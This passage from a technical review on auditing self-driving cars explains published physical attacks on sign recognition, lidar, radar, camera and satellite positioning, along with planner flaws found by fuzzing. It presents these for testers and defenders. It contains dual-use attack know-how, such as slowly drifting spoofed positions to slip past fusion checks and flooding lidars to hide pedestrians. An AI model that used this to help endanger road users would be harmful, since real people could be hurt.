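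Attackers can create false patterns with light or shadow instead of printing them. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images of objects and found that two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X, treated them as real even when they appeared only for a split second. Later researchers altered signs with shadows and with invisible infrared light. Shining light into the lens is a different kind of attack, because it disturbs the sensor instead of changing the scene. A projection leaves nothing behind for an investigator to find. It also lets an auditor test how long a false object has to be visible before the car reacts, which is difficult with a printed sign.

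### Four cars on a parking garage roof

Most of this research used models that anyone can download. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the published attacks also work on cars that people can buy. It was presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four vehicles from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they said only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognized stop signs, two recognized speed limit signs, and one recognized both, so there were five functions to attack.

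Wang, Xie and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the original teams had published their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better. The researchers then calculated each attack on two models of their own, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Five functions, three attacks and two models made 30 combinations.

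The researchers tested each combination three times, on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking garage, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the car that recognized both stop and speed limit signs. No attack worked on that car's speed limit function.

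The published success rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work. Jia and colleagues had reported the highest transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but their attack failed against all four vehicles. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest rate, 18.9% in an outdoor test on Faster R-CNN, but produced one of the two successes. An auditor who tried only Jia and colleagues' attack would have reported that the car fooled by the stickers was safe.

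The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% also overstates how much the results differ, because the figures measure different things. The original papers counted individual frames or similar small units, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. An attack that works in half the frames may never hide a sign for a whole approach.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is hard to justify because they tested only four cars, counted all sales of the five possible brands, and assumed that every model of a brand recognizes signs the same way.

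### How the cars remember signs

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars remember signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been. Three cars still remembered it in every trial, whereas an ordinary object tracker usually forgets an object within three seconds. The fourth car, which recognized only stop signs, had forgotten the sign each time.

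This memory, which the researchers call spatial memorization, makes hiding attacks harder because the attacker has to prevent every detection that could store the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier because the attacker needs only one such detection of a false sign.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Assume that a car has 20 independent moments at which it could detect a sign, and that one detection is enough to store it. If a hiding attack succeeds at each moment with a probability of 90%, it succeeds throughout with a probability of

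$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. An appearing attack with the same 90% chance at each moment is practically certain to succeed at least once. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, it would succeed in about 88% of approaches.

Real moments are not independent, because neighboring frames show the sign from almost the same angle and in the same light. An attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, both the hiding and the appearing attack would succeed in 90% of approaches. If the moments behaved like five independent groups of four, hiding would succeed in 59%. Correlation therefore helps someone who wants to hide a sign and makes a weak appearing attack less reliable. An auditor can avoid guessing how strong the correlation is by recording results for complete approaches as well as for frames.

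Wang, Xie and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a commercial car. They divide the approach into *n* stretches of road and measure the attack's success in each:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{m/n}\qquad m=\frac{D}{v\,\tau}$$

SysHA and SysAA are the estimated success rates of hiding and appearing attacks, respectively, over the whole approach. The share of frames in which the attack succeeds in stretch *i* is *f_i* for hiding and *g_i* for appearing. The car normally detects the sign from distance *D*, travels at speed *v* and needs time τ to store a sign. Together, these give *m*, the number of separate chances to store it. If an attack always fails in one half of the approach and always works in the other, its average success rate is 50%, but SysHA is zero and SysAA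 is 100%.

The researchers applied these measures to the older attacks, using printed signs outdoors and averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for τ. Against the model it was designed for, Eykholt and colleagues' attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average but had a SysHA of only 6.6%. It was weakest 5 to 10 meters from the sign, where it hid the sign in 10% of frames. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeded in 87.1% of frames but had a SysHA of 45.1%. In transfer tests, the hiding attack had an estimated success rate of 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for the same paper's appearing attack, even though the hiding attack had done better in individual frames.

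Memory also changes the effect of speed. A slow approach helps a car that keeps a detected sign in memory, because the car has more chances to detect the sign, whereas in the simulator tests described earlier it helped the attacker. With Eykholt and colleagues' frame rates, a 30-meter approach and half a second to store the sign, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 2% at 30 mph and almost zero at 5 mph. The 5 mph limit on the garage roof may therefore have made three of the cars look more resistant than they would be on a street.

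Memory cannot explain all the failures, because the car that forgot signs resisted all six attacks on it and both successful attacks were against a car that remembered them. Some of the patterns probably failed because the cars' detectors differed too much from the researchers' models. The measures also assume the separate chances are independent, so they may underestimate hiding attacks whose successes occur together.

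### Newer detectors

Newer detectors are still vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried the three older hiding attacks on six other models, including YOLO v8 and two detectors based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On average, the attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames and SysHA was 12.6%. The 6.67% on commercial cars is more fairly compared with this 12.6% than with the original papers' 51.6%, and the difference is modest.

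Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested YOLO v8 and the driving model in OpenPilot, which estimates the distance to the car ahead. They changed the pixels in recorded images instead of printing anything. When the car ahead was within 20 meters, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 meters, while the strongest calculated pattern caused an average error of 34.45 meters. An error that large must be an overestimate, since the car was at most 20 meters away, and it could make the system brake too late. Beyond 20 meters, the same attack caused errors of about 8 meters, probably because a distant car fills less of the image.

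Random noise reduced the share of stop signs that YOLO v8 found to 63%, but Auto-PGD, which had worked best on distance, left it at 89%. This is odd because a calculated attack should normally do at least as well as random noise of the same strength. When it doesn't, the tester should suspect the loss, the settings or the comparison before concluding that the detector is robust. The noise result is still useful because it suggests that poor image quality alone might hide some signs.

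Pixel attacks can reveal a weakness in a model, but an attacker at the roadside cannot control pixels that precisely. An auditor could use these attacks to find the most promising errors quickly, then print patterns only for those.

Many newer driving systems use bird's-eye-view models, which combine images from several cameras into one representation of the surroundings from above. Results for ordinary detectors may not hold for these models. A second camera may see the object from an angle at which the pattern fails, but an error in the combined representation could affect everything that relies on it. To test such a model, the auditor should optimize the pattern over images from every camera that can see the object, and measure errors in both the object's label and its position on the road.

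### Three weaknesses to look for

Attacks on signs work because detectors rely heavily on surface patterns. A stop sign with two stickers is still red and octagonal, and people recognize it at once. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that their attack failed when distance or poor light left only the sign's overall shape, color and lettering visible, so the detector could evidently use those features too. An auditor can test this by adding a blank red octagon to the controls described earlier. If the car recognizes the blank octagon but misses the altered sign, the pattern is overriding the shape.

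Another weakness is the lack of a check against the map. The signs on the garage roof were temporary and could not have been on any map, but the cars displayed the unaltered ones every time. Wang, Xie and colleagues confirmed camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system also uses a map. But a car that ignored every unmapped sign would miss real ones at roadworks, so the auditor should test what the car does when camera and map disagree.

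Cars may also accept a sign too quickly. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second, the shortest time tested. A stricter rule would make appearing attacks harder but hiding attacks easier. In the simplified case with 20 independent moments, suppose the car stores a sign only after three detections instead of one. An appearing attack with a 10% chance at each moment then succeeds in about 32% of approaches instead of 88%, but a hiding attack with a 90% chance at each moment succeeds in 68% instead of 12%. A developer who tightens the rule after a successful appearing attack should therefore repeat the hiding tests.

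### What to conclude when an attack fails

A null result applies only to the pattern and conditions tested. Lu and colleagues' early null result no longer held once researchers optimized patterns for many views. If published attacks fail, an auditor can reasonably say that someone who merely copies them is unlikely to succeed against this version of the car, but cannot tell from that result how the car would respond to a pattern designed for it.

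Before relying on a null result, the auditor should confirm that the attack works at all. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this by testing their rebuilt attacks on the original models. The auditor should film the same printed sign in the same light and run the video through the model used to calculate the pattern. If the pattern does not fool that model either, the printing or the optimization may be at fault, and the null result is not evidence that the car can resist the attack.

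Three failed runs per combination are also too few to rule out an attack. The 28 unsuccessful combinations on the garage roof total 84 failed runs, but pooling them would be misleading because the two successful combinations show that the results depend on the car, the function and the pattern.

The most informative next step is a white-box test. With the developer's model and the rules for storing signs, the tester can strengthen the attack on the stretch of road where it is weakest, instead of raising its average performance over all frames. The auditor should also test appearing attacks, which Wang, Xie and colleagues did not try on the four cars and which their measures suggest would be more likely to succeed. If the developer refuses access to the model, the report should list the patterns, the models used to make them, the speeds and the number of runs, and state that the car's resistance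 to a better-informed attacker is unknown.

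## Testing sensors, sensor fusion and positioning with false signals

Besides altering signs and roads, an attacker can interfere directly with a sensor's measurements, for example by shining laser pulses into a lidar or transmitting false satellite signals. These attacks usually take more equipment and skill than putting a sticker on a sign. Developers often rely on a second sensor to correct the first one's errors, so an auditor has to test whether a sensor accepts a false signal and whether the other sensors correct the result.

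### Adding false objects to lidar data

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times its echo. If the echo arrives after time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

$$r=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the return trip. Light travels 30 meters in 100 nanoseconds, so a timing error of that size moves a point by 15 meters. A simple lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from another pulse of the same wavelength. If the attacker's pulse is stronger than the echo and arrives at the right moment, the lidar records a point at a distance the attacker chose. The points from one scan form a point cloud, which a detector uses to find cars and people.

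To add a false object, the attacker has to time many pulses to match the lidar's firing pattern. To remove a real object, he can use the same timing to move its points elsewhere, or flood the receiver with rapid pulses so that random points replace the real echoes. Flooding requires no knowledge of the firing pattern, so it is the more serious threat to newer sensors.

Much of the early research tested false objects on a single sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16 lidar. The attack in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) could place false points only within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) could reliably add at most 200 points. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, according to *LiDAR Spoofing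 Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023). Both early teams therefore had to find sparse patterns that a detector would mistake for a car. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) quotes a claimed success rate of 75% for the 2019 attack, but that figure depends on a weakness in Baidu's Apollo software and covers only one type of lidar.

With better optics and electronics, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues placed more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's scan, across about 80 degrees. An attacker with this ability can copy the shape of a whole car and no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. Single points in the copy were off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimeters between scans.

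The same researchers tried to add false points to six other lidars but could not create a chosen shape on any of them. One older model fires two lasers at once, so the false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models either vary their firing times or send coded pulses, a feature called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, so how well they protect against an attacker varies widely. Among the models the researchers measured, variation in firing time displaced false points by at most 5.3 meters on one lidar and by up to 191 meters on another.

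Counting false points can give the wrong impression of how vulnerable a lidar is. The Livox Horizon recorded 19,182 of them, the most of any model, but they were scattered at random, so an attacker could not have used them to make a fake car appear, though he could have used them to hide a real one.

To estimate the effect on detectors, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues inserted a false car into recorded driving data at distances of up to 14 meters. Without timing variation, the attack succeeded in at least 88% of cases on average. With timing variation, the average fell to 34% or less for most detectors. Fingerprinting helped much less, reducing success by only 3% on average when the researchers assumed that 100 correctly placed points would evade it. They counted any overlap between a detection and the false car as a success, which favors the attacker. Even so, timing variation does not rule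 out an occasional false car, which may be enough to mislead a tracker.

### Removing real objects, even from a moving car

Varying the lidar's firing time offers little protection against flooding, because the attacker doesn't have to predict when the lidar will fire. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues report that flooding can clear a 10-by-10-meter area, enough to hide five cars. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains why software cannot easily restore the scene afterwards. The point cloud contains almost nothing but noise, and a single false point looks the same as a real one. Detecting that the lidar has failed should be easier, because the noise as a whole has a distinctive pattern, but the car still has to drive or stop without it.

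Most early tests used stationary lidars or cars moving at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) put a lidar on a car, drove it at up to 60 km/h on a private road and attacked it from the roadside at distances of up to 110 meters. They tried to hide a person standing beside the lane. On the Livox Horizon at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in 100% of cases between 70 and 30 meters away, and in 96% between 30 and 20 meters. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 40 and 10 meters, so its ordinary errors cannot explain the result.

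The researchers put the braking distance from 60 km/h at 20 meters, excluding reaction time. If the pedestrian had stood in the lane and reappeared in the data 20 meters away, a car with a half-second delay would have travelled 8.3 meters before braking and hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

The result for the Hesai AT128, a lidar with pulse fingerprinting, is less clear. Ordinary flooding removed at most about a fifth of its points, so the researchers adapted the attack using partial knowledge of how the lidar scans. At 60 km/h under the adapted attack, the detector missed the pedestrian in 87% of cases between 40 and 30 meters and in 50% between 30 and 20 meters. Without any attack, it missed the pedestrian in 47% and 51% of cases respectively. The attack therefore had a large effect in the farther range and no visible effect in the nearer one.

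To see how a vehicle would respond, the researchers used a small self-driving platform with an older Velodyne lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. The platform detected objects by lidar alone. At 5 km/h, it normally stopped seven meters short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The fast car in the earlier test was driven by a person, so the study makes a high-speed crash by a self-driving car plausible but doesn't demonstrate one. It also provides little evidence about cars that use cameras as well as lidar.

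*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it needs precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact. This is still a fair description of attacks that add a chosen shape, but flooding can work without exact timing, and the 2025 tests showed that attackers can aim well enough. However, those tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the attackers knew the lidar's height and used equipment they called costly.

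Attackers can also attack a lidar without a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. According to Zhang and colleagues, such interference can alter the point cloud or switch the lidar off. Jin and colleagues say a lidar can be vulnerable even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. Those tests check whether a device tolerates the interference it is likely to encounter in use, so an auditor should not accept a compatibility certificate as evidence of resistance to attack. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* also considers malware inside the lidar that activates on an external signal. If the threat model includes suppliers, the audit has to examine the lidar's software.

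### Radar

Most car radars transmit a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and they compare each echo with the wave they are sending at that moment. The longer the echo has been travelling, the more the transmitted frequency has risen in the meantime. If the frequency rises at rate *S* and the difference between the two is *f*, the distance is

$$r=\frac{c\,f}{2S}$$

The radar calculates an object's relative speed from small changes between successive echoes. An attacker can create a false object by transmitting a good imitation of its wave with an extra delay. As with lidar, an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the object appear 15 meters farther away.

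A fake radar signal has to match the pattern of the radar it imitates. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker already knows that pattern, and others in which he estimates it from the radar's transmissions and predicts the next ones. One attack that estimates the pattern can add objects, hide them or shift their apparent position. The survey also includes patches and tags that transmit nothing, so nobody can find them by searching for a transmitter. Their material changes how the radar's wave reflects, which can distort an object's measured position or speed, or hide the object.

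The attacker's signal weakens with distance, and each type of attack has its own limits. Hiding an object with a transmitter requires a signal strong enough to overwhelm the real echo, and changing an object's apparent direction requires precise control of angle. A false moving car's distance and speed must also agree with each other. If its distance shrinks by 10 meters each second but the echoes indicate a speed of 3 meters per second, software can reject it. An auditor should test false objects with and without this mismatch, because a system may reject only those that have it.

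Radar supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings in ordinary cars, so these attacks matter beyond robotaxis. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the car relies on radar alone when they trace how a radar transmitter's signal leads to a collision or sudden braking. An auditor of a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor would have to test whether the error remains after the system combines the sensors' data.

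### Cameras disturbed by sound and interference

Some cameras have an inertial sensor that measures shaking and a stabilizer that compensates for it. Sound can make the sensor register movement that isn't there, and the stabilizer then blurs an otherwise sharp image. Electromagnetic interference acts on the circuits that carry the image and can produce colored stripes. Zhang and colleagues also list an attack that works only when sound is combined with a printed pattern, so an auditor who tested the pattern alone would miss it.

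In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated blur and stripes in camera images to test how they affect driving. They ran two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one 1,130-meter route in dense simulated traffic. They altered the images either in every frame or at intervals, and left all other sensors untouched. An agent's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

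| Change to the camera images | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every fourth frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe stripes in every fourth frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes in every eleventh frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur reduced Transfuser's score by more than 99% and Interfuser's by 98%. Driving clearly got worse as blur became more frequent, but the results for stripes showed no clear pattern. Transfuser drove perfectly when every fourth frame had severe stripes but badly when only every eleventh frame did. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on whether a stripe covers something important. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since each score appears to come from a single drive and one collision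 is enough to reduce a score from 100 to 60.

Drives with similar combined scores can also differ greatly in danger. Transfuser scored close to zero in two such drives. With continuous blur, it covered 65% of the route, collided 11 times and ran three red lights. With severe stripes in every frame, it covered about three meters and committed no infraction. Interfuser's normal score was 74.2 because it drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time. An attack that made it less cautious could therefore raise its score.

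*AD²* is good evidence that these agents depend heavily on clear images, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers changed the images digitally instead of exposing a real camera to sound or interference. An attacker would have to keep up the blur while the car drove more than a kilometer. In an audit, engineers could first measure how much blur a real attack produces in the car's own camera and for how long, then repeat the simulation within those limits.

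### False positions

A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and uses these times to calculate its position and the error of its clock. The signals travel one way, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by 30 meters. The signals are weak when they reach the ground, and the format of most civilian signals is public, so a stronger transmitter nearby can imitate them. If the false signals agree with one another, the receiver calculates a wrong position without any sign of a fault.

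Because a robotaxi also matches its lidar scans to a map, its software has to combine the two positions. In a simple form of fusion, it takes a weighted average:

$$\hat{x}=w\,x_{\text{sat}}+(1-w)\,x_{\text{lidar}},\qquad w=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{sat}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{sat}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{lidar}}^2}$$

Each σ is the uncertainty the software assigns to a source, and *w* is the weight of the satellite position. If both uncertainties are 10 centimeters, each source has a weight of 0.5. If the lidar's uncertainty rises to 30 centimeters, perhaps because the car has entered an open area with few landmarks, the satellite position's weight rises to 0.9.

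Suppose the software discards any reading more than 50 centimeters from the fused estimate. A false satellite position 10 meters away would fail this check, so the attacker starts with a small error and increases it gradually. If the satellite reading has a weight of 0.9, an error of 56 centimeters moves the estimate by 50 centimeters. The false satellite reading is then 6 centimeters from the estimate, while the correct lidar reading is 50 centimeters away. If the error grows any further, the software will discard the lidar reading and follow the attacker's signal.

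Real systems are more complicated, but the example shows how fusion can preserve a false reading instead of correcting it once that reading outweighs the others. An auditor therefore needs to know how the weights change along a route, and should test satellite spoofing where the satellite weight is highest.

Attackers can also target lidar positioning. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, studied scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates the current scan until it fits the map or earlier scans. They looked for places where this fit is fragile, using the matrix

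$$H=\sum_i J_i^{\top}J_i$$

*J_i* describes how the mismatch at point *i* changes when the software moves its estimate of the car's position and orientation. The smallest eigenvalue of *H* measures how firmly the scan fixes that estimate in its weakest direction. For example, a car might be on a straight road between two smooth walls, with one pillar ahead. A hundred points on the walls fix its sideways position, but only five points on the pillar fix its position along the road. If an attacker removes those five points, every position along the road fits the scan equally well, even though the other 95% of the points are still correct.

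The researchers turned this idea into a vulnerability score, which is high where the most important points lie close together, so that one attacking device can affect them all. Such clusters are more common in open areas than in streets with buildings on every side. In simulation, flooding the lidar from a place their method chose caused an average position error of 14.1 meters, compared with 1.1 meters from random places.

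They then attacked a real ground vehicle and compared three localization methods.

| Attack on the real vehicle | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Adding points | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline claim of errors above 4.2 meters in all three methods therefore applies only to removing points. Adding points had worked better in simulation, but in the real test the attackers could affect only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. Even the smallest error, 2.8 meters, is far more than the 0.29 meters that Nagata and colleagues say is enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road.

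Several conditions favored the attackers. They knew the route in advance, which is realistic for a shuttle bus but less so for a taxi. Nagata and colleagues limited the lidar's range to 50 meters, which removed distant landmarks that might have stabilized the position estimate. The localization methods used no satellite or inertial data. The study measured the error in the estimated path, so the result does not show how far a car with full sensor fusion would have strayed from its lane.

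The follow-up *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reported that false points that move in a coordinated way can also defeat lidar positioning in city streets and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed. An auditor should therefore not assume that a street full of landmarks is safe.

### Do several sensors protect each other?

Sensor fusion is meant to make attacks harder because an attacker who deceives one sensor still has to overcome the others. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining their readings. Suppose an attack on the camera works 50% of the time and an attack on the lidar works 20% of the time, independently. If the car responds to an object when either sensor reports it, hiding an object requires deceiving both sensors, which succeeds 10% of the time. But creating a false object requires deceiving only one, so an attacker who tries both succeeds 60%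 of the time.

If the car instead requires both sensors to agree, the figures reverse, so that hiding an object succeeds 60% of the time and creating one 10%. The rules for storing signs involve the same trade-off. With a third, undisturbed sensor and a rule that two out of three must agree, both figures fall to 10%.

The third sensor helps only if it can detect the object. Wood is almost transparent to radar, and lidar has difficulty with dark or mirror-like surfaces, as Sahu and colleagues note. Extra lidars may also add less protection than their number suggests. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with each other where their views overlap, so a car may have only one covering each area.

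A single object can deceive several sensors at once. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues examined physical attacks on the fusion of these two sensors. An object's shape affects both its lidar points and its appearance in the camera image, so an attacker can search for a shape that both detectors miss. Zhang and colleagues describe how such an object could lead to a collision if both sensors keep missing it at close range.

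This attack undermines the assumption of independence in the calculation above. If the same object deceives the camera half the time and the lidar half the time, the chance of deceiving both could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Once in place, the object also needs no aiming or power. But its shape depends on particular detectors and may not work on others, so an audit should include a transfer test against a different pair.

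Fusion inside a neural network is harder to judge, because engineers may not have written an explicit rule for combining the sensors. In *AD²*, Transfuser collided 11 times when its camera images were blurred, even though its lidar worked normally. A network trained only with clear camera images may have learned to depend on them even when the lidar data is enough to avoid a crash. Interfuser generally did better under attack, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its separate safety controller. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test Interfuser without the controller.

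Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider fusion helpful but far from sufficient. Their experiment did not test this view, because the vehicle that hit the inflatable car used only lidar to detect objects. A working camera might have prevented that crash if the software allowed camera detections to override an empty lidar scan.

The clearest evidence that fusion helps comes from positioning. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues used inertial sensors to estimate the vehicle's movement independently of its lidar. They report that this exposed the attacks and limited the resulting position error. A laser cannot change the acceleration that an inertial sensor measures, so a sudden difference between the lidar and inertial estimates can indicate an attack.

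Inertial estimates are reliable only for a short time. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², the position error is 2 centimeters after 2 seconds but 2 meters after 20 seconds. Inertial data can therefore reveal a sudden jump much more easily than a slow drift. An attacker may also disturb the inertial sensor with sound.

Some sensors depend on data from other sensors, which creates another weakness. A fast car may move more than a meter in the fraction of a second a lidar scan takes, so software uses the car's estimated motion to correct the position of each point. Zhang and colleagues list an attack in which false satellite signals corrupt this correction and distort the lidar data. An engineer who counted satellite positioning and lidar as independent sources would overestimate the protection they provide.

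### What an auditor should vary

Testers should disturb one sensor at a time, then pairs of sensors. In each case, they should test both a missing signal and a false one, because a car may respond safely when a camera goes dark but continue at full speed when the camera supplies a plausible false image.

Auditors should test the size of the false signal separately from how fast it changes. For positioning, they could introduce the same three-meter error in one step, over ten seconds and over a minute. A car that passes only the first test is protected against crude attacks but may still follow a slow drift. The tests should also continue after the signal stops, because a system that rejected a correct sensor during the attack may take some time to start using it again.

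The surroundings determine how much the undisturbed sensors can help. A camera is less likely to correct a false lidar reading at night, and lidar positioning is weaker in an open area. Testers should therefore repeat lidar attacks in the dark and attacks on satellite positioning in places with few landmarks. Fog, rain and snow require actual tests because they can weaken the attacker's laser as well as the lidar. The test objects should include a pedestrian and something that radar detects poorly, because a metal car is the easiest object for radar to detect.

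An auditor also has to record the exact sensor model and its settings. In tests by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, the number of added points recorded ranged from 28 to 19,182 across seven lidars, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. If a developer replaces a lidar with a cheaper model, the old result no longer applies, even if the driving software stays the same.

Testers can try many of these combinations cheaply by adding false readings to recorded or simulated sensor data. This tests the fusion software but assumes that an attacker could produce the readings, so the most harmful cases need a physical test on the sensor. Laser tests require a closed site and eye protection. For satellite tests, engineers should feed the false signal through a cable or work in a shielded room, because an open transmission could mislead other people's receivers.

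During each test, the car should log every sensor's estimate, its weight in the fusion and any reading that the software rejects. If the car stays in its lane while receiving false satellite signals, the log can show whether the software rejected the false position or accepted it but the attack ended before the error grew large enough to matter. In the second case, a longer attack might have succeeded.

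## Testing prediction, planning and driving models that read text

A self-driving car can detect everything around it correctly and still make a wrong decision. Its planner may stop the car for boxes that are not in the way, or its prediction software may wrongly predict that a neighboring car will change lanes. A car that uses a language model may also read a sign accurately and then follow it when it shouldn't. Better sensors do little to prevent these errors, and an attacker can cause some of them with just a bicycle or by standing in a particular place.

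### Stopping a car with objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to make a planner stop needlessly. They studied behavioral planning, the step that chooses the car's next action before the software calculates an exact path. They call a planner vulnerable if harmless objects make it stop or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires. The attacker may add only ordinary things, such as a cardboard box, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian on the sidewalk or another car that obeys traffic law. A box in the lane doesn't count, because a planner should stop for it.

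To test this automatically, a program has to know when a stop is needless. The researchers therefore wrote "planning invariants", rules that name a driving situation, the limits on the added objects and the action the planner must keep to. For following a lane, the rule is roughly

$$\big(\text{every } x \in O \text{ stays clear of the car's path}\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the car does not stop}$$

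where *O* is the set of added objects. A flaw is any arrangement of objects that satisfies the left side while the planner stops anyway.

The program PlanFuzz starts from a recorded moment of driving and adds objects of random type, size and position. If a box lands in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted spot outside the lane. It then gives moving objects speeds and paths that comply with traffic rules. PlanFuzz runs the planner on each arrangement, keeps the ones that came closest to causing a stop, and varies and combines them to produce the next set.

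PlanFuzz measures how close each arrangement came to making the planner stop by reading the numbers that the planner's code compares. A planner that stops when less than 2.11 meters of road is free continues at both 2.2 and 3 meters, so its output alone doesn't show that 2.2 meters is nearer to a stop. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which a developer would have to give the auditor.

The researchers tested the planners from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware in eight driving situations. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Perception errors could not have caused them, because the researchers gave the planners the true position and size of every added object.

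| Situation | Software | What triggers the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Cars moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following closely behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop |
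| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic light | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

All seven Apollo flaws were in both tested versions and in version 6.0, the newest at the time.

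The first flaw in the table shows how a sensible precaution can go wrong. Suppose a car is on a single-lane road 2.7 meters wide, with one box just outside the lane on each side. Apollo starts with the full width of the lane as free space. For each box, it then moves the edge of that space to 0.4 meters from the box, which leaves

$$2.7 - 2\times 0.4 = 1.9\ \text{meters}$$

The code uses an assumed car width of 2.11 meters, so it classifies the lane as blocked. With no other lane to use, the car stays where it is. A human driver would have about 30 centimeters to spare on each side and would probably drive through slowly.

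Autoware kept a larger margin of 1.2 meters, so the same attack worked on wider roads. In a simulator with the complete Autoware system, the car stopped about 10 meters before the boxes and still hadn't moved about 30 minutes later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand past a box and a trash can beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

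At a stop sign, Apollo keeps a list of vehicles that arrived earlier and waits for them to leave. It counted bicycles as waiting even when they were parked well off the road, so the car never left the stop sign.

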